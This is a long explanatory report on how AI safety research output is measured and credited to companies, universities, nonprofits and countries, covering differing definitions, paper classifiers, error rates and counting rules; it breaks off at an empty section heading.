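# Who publishes AI safety research: companies, universities, nonprofits and countries

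## What the counts measure and who makes them

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended or serious harm. Universities, companies, nonprofits and government institutes all publish it. The field has no journal of record, and the leading repositories of papers have no single category for it, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University (ETO). Anyone who wants to know who produces this research, or how much of all AI research it makes up, has to pick the safety papers out from many others and note where their authors work. Several groups have done this. Their figures differ a good deal, and much of the difference comes from what each group decided to count.

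### What the research covers

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) is a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field in China. Three papers from the survey give an idea of the range.

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model in concepts that a person can follow. A group at Peking University found that a linear function could decode beliefs from the activations of large language models (the numbers that pass from layer to layer while a model processes text). The result suggests that the models can, to some extent, keep track of who believes what.

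Adversarial robustness research deals with the worst case, in which someone feeds a system inputs meant to make it fail. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI used images to attack two chatbots that accept them, Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

Dangerous-capability testing is meant to show whether a model could help with something like a weapon or a cyberattack, so that its developer can decide whether to release it or keep training it. Concordia AI classifies SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions from Shanghai AI Lab, as this kind of work. SALAD-Bench includes more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harms, malware and psychological manipulation.

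*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts technical safety work into 11 approaches. These include better ways to train models on human judgements when people struggle to judge the output, "unlearning" (deliberately making a model worse at some dangerous tasks), and ways to limit the damage from a model inclined to act against its developer's intentions.

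### Where the boundary is in dispute

ETO would count a paper showing that a bank's credit-scoring model illegally discriminates against applicants of one race as safety research. Its definition covers research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, and ETO assumes that nobody designs a credit model to break the law. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists gender bias and algorithmic fairness, along with data poisoning, among the notable clusters of safety work. Delaney and colleagues would exclude the credit paper because their subject is large-scale risk from misuse or accidents. A 2026 count of papers at three machine-learning conferences puts safety in one class and ethics and fairness in another.

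The disagreement is partly about which harms count as AI safety. Semafor, a news outlet, reported that some people in the field criticized the widening of the term beyond existential risks to matters such as bias, and others praised it. People who worry about catastrophe can fairly object that a broad count overstates how many people work on preventing it, though those who study discrimination can answer that its harms are already happening. ETO deliberately used a broad definition to cover many plausible ones, and it warns that readers with a more specific concern may have a different body of research in mind.

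Explainability causes a similar but less obvious problem. ETO counts all explainability work as safety research. Delaney and colleagues have a category only for mechanistic interpretability, which works from the model's own weights. The conference count includes interpretability as a branch of safety but puts "explainable AI" in a separate class with truthfulness and reliability, so it can count one paper as safety research and exclude another that uses similar methods.

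Safety research is also hard to separate from work on ordinary reliability. ETO counts a paper on keeping an image classifier accurate when the data shift as safety research, but usually not a paper on making classifiers more accurate in general, although accuracy is related to robustness. Delaney and colleagues doubt that any clear boundary exists between safety and capabilities research. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between a model's answers to steer its training. Researchers developed it for safety, and it also made chatbots more useful.

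Narrow definitions also differ from one another. Concordia AI counts only work on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general models and certain dangerous specialised ones, but it includes work on watermarking and deepfake detection. Delaney and colleagues treat such "systemic" work as a separate subject. In China, the usual term, 人工智能安全, covers both safety and security, so Concordia AI has to separate the two by hand, and it leaves out topics such as protecting model weights against theft.

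People using the same written definition still label some articles differently. ETO's *Documentation* reports that when CSET researchers independently labelled 256 articles a second time under ETO's definition, the labels agreed in 75% of cases. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because the question was yes-or-no.

### Papers, affiliations and citations

A corpus is the collection of papers used to make a count. The largest used here is the Merged Academic Corpus, which ETO maintains with its parent body, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It holds records of over 280 million scholarly articles, a term that covers peer-reviewed publications, working papers and preprints. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before a journal or conference reviews it, or without ever seeking review. Machine learning preprints usually appear on the server arXiv.

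Conference papers have passed peer review. The most prestigious outlets in machine learning are conferences rather than journals, above all the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which have accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions in recent years. A corpus of conference papers is clean and easy to define, but it misses a large part of safety work, which is released as preprints, workshop papers, technical reports or blog posts.

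Large databases also miss papers. Several counts draw on OpenAlex, an open index of research, but it contained no papers from Anthropic when Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used it for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, so they had to collect the company's work from its website. A corpus can also change between editions of a count. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that ETO dropped one commercial source, Web of Science, and with it roughly 7% of its publications. ETO checked that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields.

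An affiliation is the organisation that an author lists on a paper. Counters use it to identify the country and the type of organisation. ETO's corpus ties affiliations to articles rather than people, so if a professor moves from Georgetown to Oxford, her old papers still count for Georgetown. The corpus has no author data for 21% of its articles, so these can be included in a total without being credited to any country or organisation.

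The number of citations a paper has received, meaning references from other papers, is a rough measure of attention. It favours older papers, which have had longer to collect citations, so ETO compares each article with others from the same year. An article at the 90th percentile has more citations than about 90% of articles from its year, and ETO calls the top 10% "top-cited".

### Four kinds of publisher

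ETO assigns each organisation to one of four types: education, company, nonprofit or government. Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua are universities; Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are companies. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, is a nonprofit. Government institutes are the newest kind, the best known being the UK AI Security Institute. ETO takes the type from ROR, a public register of research organisations, so an organisation without an entry there has no type. This gap may most affect small, young nonprofits.

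Some organisations are hard to classify. Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, is a nonprofit, but many of its researchers hold university chairs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, under Université de Montréal, Mila and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. Whether all three get credit for his next paper depends on the counting rule.

Fellowship programmes such as MATS and SPAR pair newcomers with experienced mentors for a limited time. A fellow's paper may list the programme, the fellow's university or the mentor's employer, and sometimes it mentions the programme only in the acknowledgements. The 2026 conference count credits the programme even then, while a count based only on author affiliations would credit another organisation.

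The counts also differ in how they treat mergers. DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another Google research group, in April 2023. Delaney and colleagues exclude Google Brain's papers from before that date, but Strauss and colleagues combine "Google" and "DeepMind" for the whole period, so their "Google DeepMind" is a larger organization.

State-backed laboratories make it harder to define a government institute. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes China's largest AI safety institutions as government bodies or government-backed, including Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry think tank. None of them works mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has a safety programme but also releases its own language models.

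China's official counterpart to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing institutions, and its main function is to represent China abroad (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Its people already have jobs at Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and elsewhere. If they publish under those affiliations, a comparison of government institutes could show a body of papers from Britain and hardly any from China, however much safety research each country does.

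### The main counts

Most of the evidence comes from five counts. CSET's data team maintains ETO's *Research Almanac*, a public dashboard. Since its latest update, which ETO describes in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, it has covered articles from 2019 to 2024. For the conference count, independent researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of every accepted paper. Strauss and colleagues, most of them at the AI Disclosures Project of the Social Science Research Council, compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

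| Maker | Corpus | Period | Definition of safety research | Question a reader can answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO (*Research Almanac*) | English-language AI articles in the Merged Academic Corpus | 2019–2024 | Broad: robustness, explainability, bias, alignment and more | How much of AI research is about safety, and which countries and organisations publish it? |
| Independent researchers (2026 conference count) | All 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | Narrow: frontier AI and misalignment, with fairness and explainability in other classes | How far has safety entered the main machine-learning conferences, and which safety organisations are behind the papers? |
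| Delaney and colleagues (IAPS) | Papers on the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and preprints with a first author there | January 2022–July 2024 | Narrow: technical work against large-scale misuse and accidents | Which safety topics do these companies publish on, and which do they leave alone? |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six US universities | January 2020–March 2025 | Broad: safety and reliability before and after release, including bias | How do leading companies and universities differ in topics and citations? |
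| Concordia AI | Preprints and papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors | April 2023–May 2024 (2024 edition) | Limited to frontier models, but including watermarking and misuse | Which Chinese groups work on frontier safety, and on what? |

Concordia AI has since updated its survey, announcing the new edition in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 14 July 2026. The survey's paper database now covers 2023 to mid-2026, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

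### From papers to a distribution

To produce each of these counts, analysts first select the safety papers from the corpus, by hand or with a classifier, a program that labels each paper. They then credit each paper to the organisations or countries behind it. ETO credits an article to every country with at least one author there, while Strauss and colleagues split a paper's credit in proportion to its authors. Finally, the analysts divide each organisation's or country's credit by a total to get its share.

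Let *S* be the set of selected papers and *c*(*p*, *o*) the credit that organisation *o* receives for paper *p*. The output of *o* is the sum of *c*(*p*, *o*) over all papers in *S*, and its share is that output divided by some total *T*.

The choice of *T* deserves as much care as the other two steps. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 AI papers, 40 are on safety, and one university wrote 100 of the 1,000, including 8 of the 40. Safety makes up 4% of the AI research (40 of 1,000), the university produces 20% of the safety research (8 of 40), and safety is 8% of the university's own work (8 of 100). A headline about "the share of safety research" could mean any of these percentages.

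Some of the corpora lack the data for some of these divisions. Delaney and colleagues and Concordia AI gathered only safety papers, so no one can calculate from their data what share of AI research is about safety. Strauss and colleagues can calculate the share of generative AI research that is about safety at eleven institutions, but not worldwide. The *Almanac* and the conference count each include a total for a whole corpus, though both totals leave out a great deal of research.

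An error in selecting papers also affects the later steps. If universities write most of the fairness papers, a definition of AI safety that includes fairness raises both the size of the field and universities' share of it. Two counts can therefore show different leaders even when they list the same affiliation for every author.

Funders want such figures because money for safety research is limited and companies already pay for some of it. Delaney and colleagues argue that a philanthropist or government that ignores what companies are doing may duplicate it, and would often do better to fund different work. They add that funders can't choose grants from a count alone, because the number of papers on a topic doesn't show how promising the topic is or whether the work might do harm. Policymakers more often use the counts to find what nobody studies in public. Strauss and colleagues use their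 count to argue for giving outside researchers access to data from AI systems in use, because the companies holding the data have little incentive to publish on the harms.

Unpublished work limits both uses. ETO cannot know how much military and commercial research goes unpublished, or how including it would change the figures. Delaney and colleagues try to account for this by examining each company's incentives as well as its papers, since a company that publishes nothing on a topic may not be working on it or may be keeping its results private.

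## How a paper is classified as safety research

### ETO's definition

ETO's definition of safety research focuses on how systems behave in real use, especially whether they have few side effects, because a system that did well on its test data may face different data, stricter demands or hostile inputs once people start using it. Safety must be an article's main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough. The article must also relate directly to a working system. A method for making a system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but an argument that developers should prefer utilitarianism probably wouldn't, and neither would an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government.

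Topics that ordinarily qualify include robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values and intentions, monitoring and control, and testing in the settings where people will use a system. ETO also includes reward specification (giving a system a goal that captures what its designers want) and some measures outside the system, such as training its users.

ETO's definition covers many kinds of harm, but it leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, theoretical arguments about what fairness is, and the use of AI against existing problems such as crime. It also leaves out studies of research, such as bibliometric papers on AI safety. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify because they usually deal with incentives for developers, not how to build a safe system. Papers that mainly reframe a problem are also less likely to qualify.

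### ETO's classifier

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. The pool combined general AI articles with recent ones from conferences, workshops and repositories where safety work tends to appear, so it wasn't a random sample.

ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to these and used weak supervision, in which many crude rules label articles in place of a human reader. Each rule, or labelling function, votes on whether an article is about safety. Most of ETO's 83 functions looked for keywords, text patterns or publication years, and 14 used clusters of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only functions with a precision of at least 74% on a development set. On average, about five functions voted on each article in that set, and they disagreed on roughly a tenth of the articles.

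Software then combined the votes into provisional "weak" labels and trained a classifier on them. ETO reports that, on articles held back for validation, 73.1% of those the classifier flagged were safety research in the staff's judgement (its precision), and it flagged 79.8% of those the staff judged to be safety research (its recall). Human readers agreed on only 75% of the articles they both labelled, so a much better score would be hard to interpret.

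Finally, ETO ran the classifier over the English-language AI articles in its corpus. A separate classifier, trained on the subject tags that arXiv's authors and editors assign, identifies which articles are about AI. If it misses an AI paper, the safety classifier is not run on that paper. Keyword rules also become outdated as researchers coin new terms, and ETO's log of major changes lists no revision of the safety classifier.

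### A language model with four classes

The 2026 conference count replaced all of this with a written rubric and a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which sorts papers by title and abstract into four classes:

- AI safety, meaning frontier AI and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Each paper gets only one class, so a paper classed as fairness research cannot also be classed as safety research, as it could under ETO's yes-or-no question. The model then assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scores how central safety is to the paper on a seven-point rubric.

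The researchers revised the prompt several times and published the rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can check a classification and dispute it. They report no precision or recall in their description of the method, so the size of their error is harder to judge than ETO's.

Both methods depend on how authors describe their work. They may miss a paper whose safety result appears deep in the text, and may count a paper on general performance because its abstract has one sentence about safety. If such sentences become more common, the measured share of safety papers could rise without much change in the research.

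### Selection by hand

People can apply a definition with more judgement than a classifier, but only to a small number of papers. Delaney and colleagues limited the number by looking at three companies. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the wider literature in *AI Safety for Everyone*, so they needed a search to narrow it down. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with further terms for stages in a system's life. The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and following citations.

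The researchers then screened titles and abstracts, and read the full text of the remaining papers. A paper had to be about AI, give a clear need for safe AI as one of its motives, and offer something useful beyond one narrow application. They kept 383 papers, about one in seven.

The search words determined much of the selection before anyone read a paper. "Robust" is common in statistics, so it brings in work on outliers and mislabelled data. An interpretability paper that uses none of the three search words in its title, abstract or keywords could be included only through the much smaller citation search. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints, a limitation the authors acknowledge.

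A curated list can include blog posts and early ideas, as Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* tries to do. But its compilers concede that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", the kind that people can already write papers about.

### Starting from known laboratories

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later compared safety with AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended their earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. Their list of laboratories and researchers includes Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, METR, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The only Chinese entry is a pair of groups at Tsinghua University.

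That is a reasonable way to study what safety researchers write about, as the study intended, but a poor way to find out who they are, because ranking organisations from this corpus would largely reproduce the list. Work by a safety researcher at an unlisted university could enter the corpus in fewer ways, such as through the earlier review or the one conference on the list, NeurIPS ML Safety. China's share would depend heavily on the decision to list one university.

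The conference count gives a rough idea of how much such a list can miss. Its makers used a language model to select some 2,300 papers, then searched them for known safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. They found a connection in about 600. If they had started with the list, they would have missed nearly three-quarters of the papers.

Using citations to select papers can produce a milder form of the same problem. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a database that began with about 350 papers. Its author collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and Anthropic's model Claude kept about 3,000. The author admits that the result is biased towards the starting papers. Readers soon pointed out omissions, including everything from the online journal Distill.

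### Four papers under three sets of rules

Some well-known papers show how widely classifications can differ. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) found that commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich (2019) tested image classifiers on pictures degraded by noise, blur and similar faults. *Corrigibility* (Nate Soares and colleagues, 2015) studied how to design an agent that won't resist being corrected or switched off. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) set out much of the field's early technical agenda.

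The table applies the written rules as if every paper fell within each count's dates and venues. A classifier's actual label could differ.

| Paper | ETO | Conference count | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | Yes, as unwanted bias | No, ethics and fairness | No, ethics because of its venue |
| Degraded images | Yes, as robustness | Probably not, reliability | Yes, from the 2025 review |
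| *Corrigibility* | Doubtful: on alignment, but largely theoretical | Yes | Yes, from the 2025 review |
| *Concrete Problems* | Probably not, as a research agenda | Yes | Probably, through its authors' employers |

Under ETO's rules, the two papers furthest from concerns about advanced AI count as safety research, but the two closest might not. A broad count can therefore cover more topics than a narrow one and still leave out papers that the narrow one would include.

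### The trouble with a rare subject

Suppose that 2,000 papers in a corpus of 100,000, or 2%, are really about safety. A classifier finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other papers. These error rates are illustrative and don't describe any of the counts. The classifier correctly flags 1,600 papers and wrongly flags 980, so the measured share is

0.8 × 2% + 1% × 98% = 2.58%

Only 62% of the flagged papers (1,600 of 2,580) are about safety. The classifier missed a fifth of safety papers but still overestimated their total number. Other papers outnumber safety papers by 49 to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of them added more papers than the classifier missed.

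More generally, if *p* is the true share, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the measured share is *m* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Given the error rates, the true share is *p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). Small changes in *f* have a large effect on the results. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the measured share would be 2.09%, close to the true share, but almost a quarter of the flagged papers would be wrong. With a rate of 2%, the measured share would be 3.56%, and most of the flagged papers would not be about safety.

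The errors also distort comparisons. If the true share doubled from 2% to 4%, the share measured by the classifier in the example would rise by only 61%, from 2.58% to 4.16%. Wrongly flagged papers also blur the differences between producers. If these papers are spread across countries in the same way as AI research in general, they move each country's measured share of safety research towards its share of all AI research.

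ETO's precision of 73.1% may not hold for the whole corpus, because precision depends on how common safety papers are among the articles tested. ETO also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which averages the classifier's performance on safety and non-safety articles. Together, the scores imply that about 31% of the validation articles were safety research and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest.

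The error rate across all AI articles is probably far lower than 13%, since the validation pool contained many papers that nearly qualified and most AI papers look nothing like safety research. A 13% rate would make a count of a rare subject badly wrong. The share of papers flagged also limits the error rate, because a classifier that flags 3% of a corpus can't be wrongly flagging much more than 3% of the other papers. Finding the actual rate would require checking a random sample from the full corpus, and ETO's documentation doesn't mention such a check.

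### Broad against narrow

Better classifiers would not settle what belongs in the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue in the 2025 review for a broad conception of AI safety. They think that tying the field to existential risk shuts out researchers with other approaches, misleads the public about the work, and turns people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general. They cite the variety of the 383 papers they reviewed as evidence. The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, and they connect this work to the older tradition of reliability engineering.

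The evidence is weaker than the argument. A search for "robust" in mostly peer-reviewed literature was bound to find plenty of work on noise. The search shows that such research exists, which people who prefer a narrow definition already accept. They object to giving it the same label as research on catastrophe.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the label "AI safety" and applies it to any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but find that the same community often treats work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Because the boundary affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult, they want people to judge each effort by how well it reduces harm. Their broader definition would include much of the privacy, policy and philosophical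 work that ETO excludes, but it would be hard to use for counting papers, since an abstract doesn't always make clear what a project is for.

The main objection to a broad total is that it hides how little work addresses the worst outcomes. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* says that most of the papers are not substantive and that academics write them to build careers. This is one person's impression after a month of reading about the field, and it concerns papers that were already supposed to be about safety.

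The conference count has firmer numbers, and they show a similar pattern. Of the 2,328 papers in its narrow safety class, 657 are on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness. Only 55 are on evaluating dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, and nine on control, which means containing a model that may be working against its developers. A paper's topic is an imperfect guide to its relevance to existential risk, because an interpretability method might turn out to be the best way to catch a deceptive model. The researchers wanted to score each paper's relevance, but they found that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

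Some objections to widening the term are political. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reported in 2024 on a panel of a White House advisory committee. One attendee worried that a wider term would group content moderation, a partisan subject in the United States, with the nonpartisan goal of preventing bioweapons.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They treat both systemic injustice and existential risk as later additions to that original meaning. Calling existential risk an addition is debatable, since human extinction is a harm to health. They don't say whether the expansion is progress. They argue that it encourages a fuller assessment of risks but has also set parts of the field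 against each other.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of the AI ethics papers in their 2026 study never refer to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Their method probably exaggerates the separation between the two fields, because they gathered the two groups of papers from different venues and laboratories.

When a count publishes its categories separately, readers can adapt it to their own definition of safety. For example, someone who regards fairness as safety can add the conference count's ethics class to its safety class and calculate a new share. ETO's public labels are harder to adapt because they mark each AI work in OpenAlex as true or false for safety, with no subtopic. A reader interested only in catastrophic risk has to sort the flagged papers again.

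## How a paper is credited to organisations and countries

Many computer science papers have authors at several organisations, so analysts counting safety papers have to decide who gets the credit for each one. They can credit every organisation in full, divide the credit among them, or give it all to the organisation that led the work.

### Three counting rules

Under full counting, every organisation on a paper gets credit for a whole paper, however few of the authors work there. If *c*(*p*, *o*) is again the credit that organisation *o* receives for paper *p*, then

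*c*(*p*, *o*) = 1 if at least one author of *p* lists *o*, and 0 otherwise.

ETO uses full counting for both countries and organisations. Its tables give the number of safety articles "with at least one author" from each.

Fractional counting divides a single credit. If *n* people wrote the paper and *k* of them work at *o*, then

*c*(*p*, *o*) = *k*/*n*.

Strauss and colleagues use author-level fractional counting, which divides the credit for a paper equally among its authors. Waltman and van Eck (2015) use this name in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* to distinguish the rule from versions that divide the credit equally among the paper's addresses, organisations or countries.

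Primary attribution gives all the credit to the organisation judged to have led the work, so *c*(*p*, *o*) is 1 for that organisation and 0 for the rest. The 2026 conference count ranks organisations this way and includes a second ranking by any affiliation, which is close to a full count. First-author counting is similar to primary attribution but needs no judgement about who led, though it makes little sense in fields that list authors alphabetically. Delaney and colleagues use something like first-author counting to select preprints.

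### One paper under each rule

Suppose five people write a safety paper. The first three work at Berkeley, the fourth at Google DeepMind in London and the fifth at Tsinghua, and the Berkeley group leads the project.

| Rule | Berkeley | Google DeepMind | Tsinghua | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fractional, by organisation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
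| Primary attribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The actual counts would each credit the paper differently. Strauss and colleagues track only eleven institutions, none of them Chinese, so they would leave out Tsinghua's 0.2 and add 0.8 to their totals. DeepMind would get no credit in the conference count's primary ranking, and Berkeley would get the credit only if it was on the researchers' list of safety organisations. Delaney and colleagues would include the paper only if DeepMind had put it on its website. Concordia AI would have to decide whether one author in five is a substantial Chinese contribution.

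Full counting credits a joint paper more than once, so the shares can sum to more than 100%. For example, if six of ten papers have only American authors, two have only Chinese authors and two have equal numbers of both, full counting gives the United States 80% of the papers and China 40%. Fractional counting gives them 70% and 30%. A share of 80% under full counting therefore doesn't mean that all other countries together have only 20%.

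The rule also affects comparisons between companies and universities. In Strauss and colleagues' data, universities had 795 safety papers and companies had 383 before adjustment for authorship. Fractional counting reduced these to 438 and 255, which raised the companies' share of the combined total from 33% to 37%. The university papers evidently had a larger proportion of authors from outside the universities counted than the company papers had from outside the companies counted.

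When an author has two employers, Waltman and van Eck would split the author's share between them. Strauss and colleagues allow one affiliation per author and choose an institution they track if the author lists one. Under this rule, if the Tsinghua author also had a post at Microsoft, Microsoft would receive the whole 0.2. It tends to favour the eleven institutions over everyone else.

### Choosing between the rules

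The counting rule's effect on a country's total depends on how much its researchers collaborate with researchers abroad. Waltman and van Eck compared the rules on articles and reviews from 2009 and 2010 in Web of Science, across all sciences. Moving from full counting to fractional counting by address cut the American total by 16% and China's by 12%, but Germany's by 29%, England's by 32% and Switzerland's by 42%. The United States went from having about 2.6 times as many papers as China to 2.5 times as many, and from 4.2 times as many as England to 5.2 times as many.

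Those papers are old and few of them concern AI, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to safety research, though the direction of the effect is probably the same. A full count is likely to overstate the output of countries such as Britain and Switzerland, if their safety researchers also write many papers with foreign colleagues. The choice among fractional methods mattered much less. For each of the 25 countries studied, dividing credit by author, address or organisation gave totals within 1.5% of each other. The difference could be larger for a single organisation, as it is for Berkeley in the invented paper.

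*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes that full and fractional counting arguably measure different things, with full counting measuring participation. A full count is therefore the right one for finding how many safety papers British institutions contributed to, but finding how much of the work they did requires a fractional count. For comparisons between universities, *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012) prefers fractional counting, mainly because full counting includes joint papers several times.

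Critics often object that fractional counting gives the same credit to the person who ran the experiments and the person who commented on a draft. Waltman and van Eck accept that it can misjudge a single paper, but they expect the errors to cancel out over a large number of papers, and they note that full counting also treats authors equally. Their answer is convincing for a country with thousands of papers, but weaker for a nonprofit with a few dozen or a company whose staff often supervise outside projects. If the supervisor is usually one of eight authors and usually contributes more than an eighth of the work, the company will get too little credit on most of these papers, and the errors won't cancel out.

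Many bibliometric studies don't explain why they chose their rule for crediting papers. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) reports that this choice could affect the results in two-thirds of a sample of 99 studies.

### The London office

It isn't obvious which country should get the DeepMind author's credit, since the office is in London and the parent company is American.

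| Rule | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, by office | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full, by parent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fractional by author, by office | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fractional by author, by parent | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The country credited with a paper depends on how software matches the text of the affiliation. ETO tries to link each organisation to an entry in ROR, the public register, and takes the country from that entry. If it finds no entry, it uses its own model to identify the country. OpenAlex also takes the country from a matching ROR entry, but otherwise uses the country named in the address. A paper with the affiliation "Google DeepMind, London" is therefore credited to Britain if the affiliation matches an entry for a British organisation, but to the United States, despite the London address, if it matches an entry for Google as a whole.

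The *Almanac* lists each leading company under a single country, for example Microsoft under the United States and Robert Bosch under Germany. This label applies to the company rather than to its individual papers, so ETO may not have credited every paper from Microsoft's laboratories abroad to the United States.

ETO's corpus also doesn't group the parts of an organisation under their parent. It may list "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" separately, for example. Under full counting, a paper with authors at both would count once for each, so adding the two totals would count it twice for Google.

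An author's nationality doesn't affect which country is credited, because ETO assigns countries to organisations, not to people. The notes to the *Almanac*'s tables nevertheless refer to "author nationality". A Chinese citizen at Berkeley, for example, adds to the American total, and the credit doesn't change if that person later moves. The counts show where people worked when they published, so they are a poor guide to where a country's safety researchers trained or how many it has now.

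### Papers with no affiliation

ETO's worldwide total includes papers it can't credit to any country because they lack affiliation data, so countries' measured shares are too low.

Let *s* be a country's true share of the papers under full counting, and let *v* be its coverage, meaning the proportion of its papers that the data correctly link to it. The measured share is then

*m* = *s* × *v*.

For example, if a country contributed to 30% of papers but its affiliations were recorded for only 70% of those, its measured share would be 21%. The missing nine percentage points would not be added to any other country's share. Full counting raises the sum of the shares and missing affiliations lower it, so a sum close to 100% would not show that the data were complete.

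One correction is to leave papers without affiliations out of the total. If 70% of the papers had complete affiliations and the rest had none, dividing 21% by 0.7 would give back 30%. This works only if the country is as common among the papers without affiliations as among those with them. Without that assumption, its true share could be anywhere from 21%, if none of the papers without affiliations came from that country, to 51%, if all of them did.

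Ratios between countries are safer, but only under one condition. For countries A and B,

*m*(A)/*m*(B) = *s*(A)/*s*(B) × *v*(A)/*v*(B).

The measured ratio of A's output to B's equals the true ratio only when coverage is the same for both. Suppose A's true share is 30% and B's is 20%, so A produces 1.5 times as much as B.

| Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Measured share of A | Measured share of B | Measured ratio |
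|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 21% | 14% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 80% | 18% | 16% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 60% | 24% | 12% | 2.0 |

For the same true output, two countries can therefore appear nearly equal, or one can appear to publish twice as much as the other. A country's share will also seem to fall over time if coverage of its papers gets worse.

In ETO's corpus, 28% of distinct organisations have no country listed. The share of papers without a country is probably lower, because many of these organisations likely appear on few papers, and those papers may also have co-authors at organisations with a listed country.

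### Whether coverage is equal

Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, compared how OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, and the commercial database Scopus credit papers in leading journals to 200 German institutions. They kept only the 639 journals for which both databases held nearly the same number of papers, so that any remaining difference would mostly come from affiliations. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus. The gap varied considerably between fields, publishers and journals, but the two databases ranked the institutions in almost the same order. Lovakov and Sterligov conclude that OpenAlex is suitable for comparing institutions but not yet for evaluations that depend on absolute numbers.

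This is fairly reassuring for comparisons within one country. But German institutions in prestigious journals are an easy case, and safety research relies heavily on conferences and preprints. African publications may be a harder case. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) found more gaps in affiliations than in authors' names, and much better records for papers that also appear in Scopus or Web of Science. Countries that publish more outside those two databases could therefore have lower coverage.

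Publishers can also cause gaps. Jahn (2025), in *Decrease in affiliation metadata*, warned that only about 6% of the articles Elsevier published in 2025 had affiliation data in a new version of OpenAlex, after a decline that began with articles from 2024. ETO combines several sources, so it may be able to fill such a gap. If it can't, countries whose researchers publish more often in Elsevier journals will lose more credit than others.

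OpenAlex says its matching software can miss institutions or assign papers to the wrong ones, especially when an institution was recently added to ROR. Many safety nonprofits are young, so these errors may be more common for them than for old universities.

### ETO's revised data

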